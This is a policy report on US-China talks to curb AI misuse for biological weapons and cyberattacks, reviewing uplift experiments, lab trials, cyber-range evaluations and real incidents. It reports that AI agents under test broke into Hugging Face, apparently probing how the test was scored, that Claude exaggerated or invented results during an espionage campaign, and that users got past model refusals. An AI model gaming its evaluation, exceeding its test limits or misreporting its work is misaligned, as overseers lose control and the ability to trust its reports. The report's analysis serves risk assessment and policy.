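# Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors: biological and cyber misuse in talks between great powers

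## What the problem is and who would have to solve it

The public can buy inexpensive access to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology, and some are free to download. Governments fear that terrorists, criminals or lone individuals will use such systems to do damage that once took a state or a large team of specialists, chiefly by making biological weapons or breaking into the computers that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on. Most of the leading systems come from the United States and China, which compete hard over AI but could also do the most to prevent this misuse. In 2026 their leaders began to discuss doing so together.

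A case from that year illustrates the problem. Between late September and early October, an intruder broke into several South Korean financial firms and copied personal data on about 67,000 people, by the count in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The intruder used ARTEX, a free program from China that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's consent to find weak points. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the intruder relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash and also used GLM-5.3, both Chinese models, and the American Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike, the American security firm that investigated, believes with moderate confidence that the intruder was a Chinese speaker looking for money.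 Nobody had confirmed the person's identity when the firm published its findings, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

CrowdStrike's findings don't establish how skilled this hacker was, but the evidence from an earlier campaign is clearer. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in about 55 countries. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and no state backing, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. But the targets were easy. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that the attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed controls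 and used no flaw in the product.

In the biological case, a handful of people with no laboratory background would get planning and instruction from a model built on another continent. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan writes that AI tools without enough restrictions could make this possible, and he finds it the most worrying of the misuses he lists.

### Terms

A *malicious actor* is a person or group that seeks to use AI for serious harm. Here the term mostly means terrorists, criminal groups and individuals outside any government, and it includes the South Korean intruder.

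*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it before. The word comes from nuclear policy, where the main worry was that more states would get the bomb. Software spreads far more easily than nuclear weapons. The developer of ARTEX, software meant for authorised tests, took the original offline on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. Copies, altered versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, the FBI reported.

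*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other available means, such as web search. Suppose that 5 novices in 100 can finish a difficult task with a search engine, and 20 in 100 can finish it with an AI model as well. The uplift is the difference, 15 in 100. A model may therefore provide detailed information about a dangerous subject and still give little uplift, because the user could have found the same information by searching or was already an expert. Some writers use the word more loosely. Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar who replied to Chan, measures uplift against the actor's baseline skills, which means also counting help that a textbook would have given.

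A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) gave the security worries around its limited release as the reason to reopen talks with China. A model can lose the frontier label within a year and still be able to do just as much harm.

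How a developer releases a model matters a great deal for misuse. An *open-weight model*, such as China's Kimi K2.5, is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a *hosted model*, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse them or close accounts. Developers of open-weight models often run a service with its own checks too, but users can avoid these checks by running a private copy.

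*Safeguards* are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. That is a much weaker result than finding that the models would give such help. Safeguards also differ between models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. They offer it as an instance of a broader gap between Chinese and American models, though one evaluation of one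 model cannot establish such a gap.

### Three dangers that officials name together

When US and Chinese officials discuss AI risk, they usually group several different risks together. On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same interview, he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi linked preventing AI security risks with keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" and explained them by saying that the technology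 "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a play on "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's name for AI at any level of capability.

These statements refer to three separate dangers. The one at issue here is misuse by third parties, in which people who answer to neither government use a model to do serious harm. Bessent had this danger in mind after the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, when he promised a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

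Use by states' own forces is a separate problem. In early December 2026, American officials told the *New York Times* that hackers linked to China had most likely broken into US government systems, including FBI and CIA networks, and the tool was again ARTEX, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Trump dismissed the breach, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

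AI can also act outside human control. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps without supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. No criminal or government had directed them to attack Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A Chinese model helped to contain the incident, according to the headline of International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

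Bengio and colleagues instead sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. This separates what people do with AI from what AI does without being told to, but it puts a criminal gang and an intelligence service in the same category. That makes sense for a scientific assessment, since the same AI capability can serve both. It works less well for talks between governments, because the intelligence service may belong to one of the governments taking part.

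In practice a single event can look like any of the three. On the first morning of the South Korean breaches, a bank's security staff might have seen that data had been taken and that some of the traffic led to a server in Hong Kong. A thief or an intelligence service could have done this, and Chinese-made software would fit the second explanation quite well. It could even have been a lawful security test, since ARTEX needs very little from a person once someone has set its goal, and an agent that exceeded the limits of its assignment would leave much the same traces. CrowdStrike was led towards a thief largely by the intruder's carelessness. Folders on the attacking servers were open to anyone, and investigators found records of AI sessions in them, including questions about where to sell stolen Korean data. If the intruder had been more careful, the bank and both governments would have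 remained uncertain for longer.

The guess matters because each danger calls for a different kind of bargain. Both governments are potential victims of third parties, and Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor to the exchange with Chan, argues that they can act on this without limiting each other's AI development at all. Limiting what their own hackers and armies may do is arms control, which brings suspicion with it. Preventing loss of control depends first on how carefully a developer builds, tests and confines its systems. The remedies overlap, which is one reason the subjects keep merging in the talks. For example, a test of how well a model can break into networks is useful whoever the attacker might be.

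### Why Washington and Beijing, and who else

The usual reason for starting with the United States and China, as Chan explains, is that their companies build and run the vast majority of the top models and the most powerful computing clusters are in the two countries. He gives no figures for either share, but the FBI's list of models that attackers can connect to ARTEX fits his claim. Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are all American or Chinese. Rules that bound developers in these two countries would therefore cover most of the models a malicious actor would want to use, at least when they are released.

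Russia has a smaller role. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time in November 2026 but agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, KJZZ reports; the AI guardrails involved only Trump and Xi. Russia may matter more as a place from which criminals operate, though the firewall attacker's language does not prove where that attacker lived.

Other states are also involved, as victims, regulators and sources of shared evidence. The AI models known to have been used against South Korean banks were all built elsewhere. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. The published list names China but not the United States or Russia. Zheng doubts that two governments can manage the problem alone, since AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use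 everywhere. He considers cooperation between them necessary but far from sufficient, and wants them to bring any understanding they reach to the UN. Qi adds that many developing countries are heavily exposed to AI-enabled crime and have little capacity to police it, so an arrangement that only withheld technology from them would leave them worse off.

It is not obvious who in either government would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reviews the American agencies with some claim to the subject, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the State Department, and finds that none clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models with cyberattacks in mind, but the process is voluntary and contested.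 China has a similar problem, with responsibility spread across regulators, economic ministries, security services and the army. Companies own the models and would have to apply whatever the governments agreed.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments *Track 1*. The AI dialogue that Bessent described in a speech on 10 November 2026 is a Track 1 dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it is to cover methods of testing models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. *Track 2* means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot bind their governments and so can try out an idea without committing anyone to it.

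The best-known Track 2 series began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing first brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Chan, Qi and Zheng all write as members of it. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these meetings with helping to prepare the first government-to-government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. That influence is hard to prove, and the Geneva talks achieved little, which Zheng blames on differing views of the threat and the change of administration in Washington. Still, in their 2026 exchange the Track 2 members set out shared safety guidelines, the sharing of information about misuse and an emergency channel, some months before officials announced their own channel.

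### The chain of reasoning

The case for cooperation between the United States and China against misuse rests on five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. AI gives malicious actors uplift. This would be false if such people could do as much with a search engine, or if what holds them back is something AI cannot supply.
2. Capable models spread to them. This would be false if developers could keep the dangerous abilities behind safeguards that hold.
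3. Both rivals are exposed to the harm. If one of them could expect the damage to fall only on the other, it would have little reason to bargain.
4. Neither can stop the spread alone. If American controls on American companies were enough, for instance, Washington would not need Beijing.
5. A limited agreement is possible, and each side can check that the other is keeping it. These are really two claims, since governments can sign what they cannot verify.

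Claims about how much AI helps attackers may be true of cyberattacks but not of biological attacks, or the reverse. An intruder can do everything from a computer, while someone who wants a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and work with them by hand. AI may help much less with that lab work than with work done on a computer.

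## How AI could help someone make a biological weapon

Policy documents usually divide making a biological weapon into four broad stages: planning, acquiring material, production and release. An attacker has to get through all four, so how much help with one stage matters depends on the attacker's chances at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of success at each of planning, acquisition and release, but only a 5% chance at production. Its overall chance is 0.625%. A tool that made good planning certain would double this to 1.25%, while a tool that raised the chance at production to 50% would multiply it by ten, to 6.25%. Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons is therefore about production.

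The dispute also involves two kinds of tool. General chat models, such as Claude and GPT, answer questions in ordinary language and may raise the floor, meaning that a novice could do what used to take training. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. They may raise the ceiling, meaning that an expert could use them to design something more harmful than its natural equivalent. Experiments with human participants have mostly tested chat models.

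### What has stopped amateurs

Much of the knowledge an amateur lacks at the planning stage is public, but it is scattered through specialist literature, and a beginner cannot easily tell good sources from bad ones. Bengio and colleagues find that novices can gather relevant information and adapt it to their own situation faster with a chat model than with web searches. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that in 2025 Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look up a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

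A chat model can offer guidance on technical and regulatory obstacles, but someone trying to make a biological weapon still has to buy materials from other people. Suppliers may ask questions, the law restricts some substances, and companies that make DNA to order can turn away suspicious customers. Production also requires equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to experts cited in Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*.

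Producing a biological weapon involves working by hand with living material and noticing when something has gone wrong. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, told Australia's ABC that having the recipe is different from being able to carry it out, Zaobao reports. But he also thinks that the need for expertise has limited the danger for decades, and that AI is weakening that barrier.

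An amateur who got this far could still fail to disperse the agent. Chan calls dispersal a key bottleneck and suggests that AI tools could help with it, but he doesn't explain how, and no public experiment seems to have tested this.

### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult had earlier tried to make biological weapons, with advantages that few terrorists have: money, its own laboratories, years of work without effective police interference, and a man with graduate training in biology to lead the effort. Several times in the early 1990s, its members released what they had produced, with no known deaths. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, a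 Washington think tank. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy made the programme easy to start and fund but distorted its development and the assessment of its results.

Sceptics conclude from this case that a chatbot will not be enough, because a scientist and a large budget were not. But the case can also support the opposite conclusion. If the cult failed partly because nobody competent was checking the work, an outside expert willing to point out mistakes might have helped it a great deal, and people fear a chat model could come close to filling that role. One failure from thirty years ago is too little evidence to decide between these readings.

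The sceptical reading is based on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down or teach. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish several kinds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Some is bodily, like the steady hand that comes with practice. Some is expert judgement that a person could put into words but usually hasn't. Some belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together, and no single member has all of it.

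A chat model cannot give its user manual skill, but it can put unwritten judgement into words, and some models can also examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. But Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge.

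Jia and colleagues of SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, reply that critics treat easy and difficult skills as a single barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They point out that thousands of students, some still at school, do laboratory work every year. They base these estimates on about 60 years of combined experience rather than measurement. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that the simplest route to serious harm needs only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because a full demonstration would be dangerous to publish.

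### Tests on a screen

The best-known test of what chat models know about such work is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question concerns a practical problem in a virology laboratory and lists several statements, from which the person or model must pick every correct one. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed 1 time in 32. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who took the test for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI or colleagues. The leading model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

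The 94% figure compares the model with people and is not the share of questions it answered correctly. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end. Some scores come from only part of the test. The Beam evaluation, for example, excluded 172 of 279 questions because they needed images.

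When models scored below experts on such tests, developers could cite the results as evidence that a model was safe. Models now outperform experts on most of these tests, and a co-author of the main laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), concludes that the tests alone can no longer settle whether a model is safe. A high score doesn't rule out danger, but it also doesn't show that a beginner could use what the model knows.

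Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring how much AI improves a novice's abilities. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with several chat models and some with only the internet, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

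The blog post *Novice Uplift?* (2026) objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. This is a fair point about the headline number, since a novice who gets five in six answers wrong is far from competent. But the low score is less reassuring about the future, because novices could come closer to the models' own scores just by learning to use them better.

### Trials in a laboratory

Sceptics also object that AI's performance on a test doesn't show how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues examined this in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common and harmless procedure. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. The groups were far too small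 to show a real difference, and staff helped participants who got stuck. In an earlier version of the exercise, the chat model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone used safe materials to attempt tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The filters that normally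 block dangerous questions were turned off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without safeguards.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both the trial's designers and the outside forecasters had expected far more.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
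|---|---|---|
| Rates the designers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rates that experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row leaves open whether AI made a difference, because with only nine successes among 153 people, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would manage such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would manage it with AI, but the true number could plausibly be anything from 7 to 26. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own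 summary, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems right for these models and these users.

Some weaker evidence suggests that AI helped modestly. Of the people with AI, 69% learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn some manual skills better by watching than by reading.

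The trial's results on tacit knowledge partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But only about 6% of all participants could do the three core tasks, even with weeks of paid time and a stocked laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. Working in secret would presumably have made the work harder.

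### How much a trial of 2025 models can say about today's

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to look again at why the AI group had done so poorly. They concentrated on one task that begins with a choice made entirely on a computer and continues with work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but only 12 people completed the task, so poor manual skill looked like the main problem.

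The notebooks weaken the claim that a lack of manual skill held most participants back. Many had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate for the manual part at up to 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. The chat models had often given bad advice. If good advice had led all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands, and it covers only one task.

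Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. It is reasonable to expect a new trial to find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Results from such trials lag behind new models partly because the trials take so long. According to METR, a team of four spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

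### What developers have concluded

Developers cannot wait that long, so they use quicker tests to decide whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in this area, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any earlier model, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning. All three companies were acting as a precaution, though Anthropic did have one suggestive result. People using versions of its models without safeguards had done substantially better than people with only the internet at tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. But earlier company trials of this kind had only around 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues.

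By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. This statement is stronger than the precautionary ones of 2025, but it concerns groups that already have resources, so it is little evidence of how much the model would help a lone beginner. It is also a company's judgement of its own product, and developers often withhold the details of biological tests because publishing them could do harm.

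In September 2026 Anthropic also disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, including studies of how to make viruses more infectious to humans. The company closed the accounts, according to Zaobao. Digi24 reports that some of the users had got around the model's restrictions after it refused their requests. The cases show that the people who worry a developer may be trained scientists, though they don't prove that anyone meant harm, because laboratories do similar experiments for good reasons, such as preparing for a pandemic.

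### Design tools and the people who can use them

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks the more immediate danger is that AI will help organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Digi24 reports her view that AI amplifies their expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a specialist in a neighbouring field uses AI to fill a gap in their knowledge. Such a person may gain more than a novice, who can't judge the answers, or a specialist in the field itself, who doesn't need them.

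Design tools matter most for these people. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to compose complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The result shows that a model can produce a working genome, but not that the same method would produce a human pathogen. Bengio and colleagues note that many AI-generated designs fail when tested, so although the tools save time on design, a user still needs a laboratory and the skill to make and test one candidate after another.

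Biological AI tools have far fewer safeguards than the leading chat models. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. This means about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both high-risk and fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. Restricting these tools would hinder medical research, because scientists also use them to design medicines and vaccines.

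For now, these tools are hard to operate, which gives some protection. A chat model might remove that protection by choosing a tool and running it for the user. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The models could run the two tools in the study, but most did so inconsistently. Hosted models often refused when the task involved viruses or looked risky. More biological detail from the user did not reliably improve the results, so even an expert might not know how to get the best out of such a system. AI may eventually extend what both novices and experts can do, but the study covers only the first steps of using a tool and did not require any design to work in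 a laboratory.

Little is known about how much AI would help a team of experts make a biological weapon. METR notes that such teams are harder to recruit for studies than novices, and that success is harder to define when the aim is something new. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, expects design tools to be most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy movement of materials across borders and practical know-how shared online.

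### What is established and what is inferred

Experiments have shown that chat models outscore most specialists on a written test of practical virology, and that novices do better on biology problems when they use these models. It is also fairly well established that the models of mid-2025 did not make many beginners competent in the laboratory within eight weeks. Today's models would probably help beginners more, but this is a well-supported inference from the errors that newer models have stopped making, not an experimental result.

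These results are indirect evidence about whether AI could help someone make an actual weapon. Testing that directly could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Nobody has publicly measured whether AI helps a group through all four stages, and the public evidence on acquisition and release is especially limited.

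In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found novices five times as successful with AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently expect other obstacles, such as materials, organisation and intent, to offset much of the gain. Even so, a doubling would be serious because such an outbreak could kill millions of people.

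## How AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack

In a cyberattack, an AI model can do much of the work itself instead of advising a person. Researchers can test this on practice networks, and security companies have investigated real attacks in which spies and criminals used AI. The evidence is therefore firmer than for biological weapons, although it is stronger on how AI affects the speed and scale of attacks than on how much it helps a complete beginner.

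### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder has to find a target and a flaw in it, get in, move through the network to something valuable, and then do damage, steal data or extort money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using AI in nearly all of these stages. In September 2025 the company detected a spying campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

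In GTG-1002, people chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed several networks at once and catalogued the services running on them, which would otherwise have taken a larger team. AI has also made it cheaper to find unknown flaws. In November 2026 researchers at Calif, a security start-up, announced a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies rely on. They said that with AI they had found it in one hour and written working attack code in two more, for less than $200 in AI fees, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Because they were experts, their claim is evidence that AI makes this work faster and cheaper, but it doesn't show what a novice could do.

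An attacker may not need a new software flaw to break in. The firewall attacker of early 2026 relied on weak passwords, and AI seems to have contributed more to the scale of the attack than to its ingenuity. GTG-1002 did exploit software flaws. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and prepare the attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes each, one person could in principle approve 48 such attacks in an eight-hour day.

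An intruder usually starts with limited access and has to find out where the valuable data is and which accounts can reach it. This used to take patience and experience. Claude tested stolen login details across the network and worked out what each one gave access to, while people decided whether to enter the most sensitive systems. At peak times it carried out several operations a second, faster than any human team could. But sustained activity is conspicuous, and it eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign.

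The last stage of an attack depends on the attacker's goal, which is information for a spy and usually money for a criminal. Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting one set of stolen data for GTG-1002, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. In a separate 2025 case, criminals used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. They threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, and some demands reached half a million dollars, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree* reports. The criminals used Claude to make decisions as well as to do technical work. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025) notes that they let it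 decide which data to steal and work out suitable ransoms from the victims' financial records.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002. People still made the most important decisions and had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented it, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The case is weak evidence for that, since a well-resourced team built and ran the system. Free programs such as ARTEX have since made the conclusion more plausible, because users no longer have to build such a system from scratch. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to China but published no evidence for this.

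### What criminals have gained

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) provides better evidence about people with little skill. It describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who used AI to make and sell ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals could already buy such tools from one another, so AI helped this seller less than it appears, and the buyers may have gained only another supplier.

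Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that 67.3% had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In November 2026, Google reported that criminals were going beyond simple chatbot questions and using AI agents to study security updates for clues to the flaws those updates fix, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

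Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the security news site CyberScoop, they included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, which are programs or methods for taking advantage of a flaw. The cases better support the view that AI has reduced the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals than CyberScoop's view that AI has removed it. Anthropic can observe only the users of its own models and reports only on those it catches, who may be less careful than the rest. Real crimes also have no comparison group, unlike the laboratory trials in biology, so nobody can say how many of these people would have managed without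 AI.

### Tests of what models can do alone

Controlled tests can show how much of an attack a model can complete without a person. The best known come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a practice network on which an attack takes 32 steps, from first survey to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

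In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews a dispute in which sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests. If two companies' models reached similar results within weeks, Mythos was less exceptional than its launch suggested, but AI's cyber capabilities had still advanced.

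AISI measures progress with shorter, self-contained tasks. It times human experts on each task or asks them to estimate how long it would take. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The length would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

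AISI can no longer measure the best models well in this way. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the computing limit AISI imposes to keep results comparable. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two studies used different tasks and success rates, so their rough agreement on the pace is more informative than either exact number.

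The range results call for more caution, because AISI's practice networks leave out much of what stops an intruder in real life. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the security tools that many companies run are missing. The model is also not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access. Many such networks exist, and models can also attack some live systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

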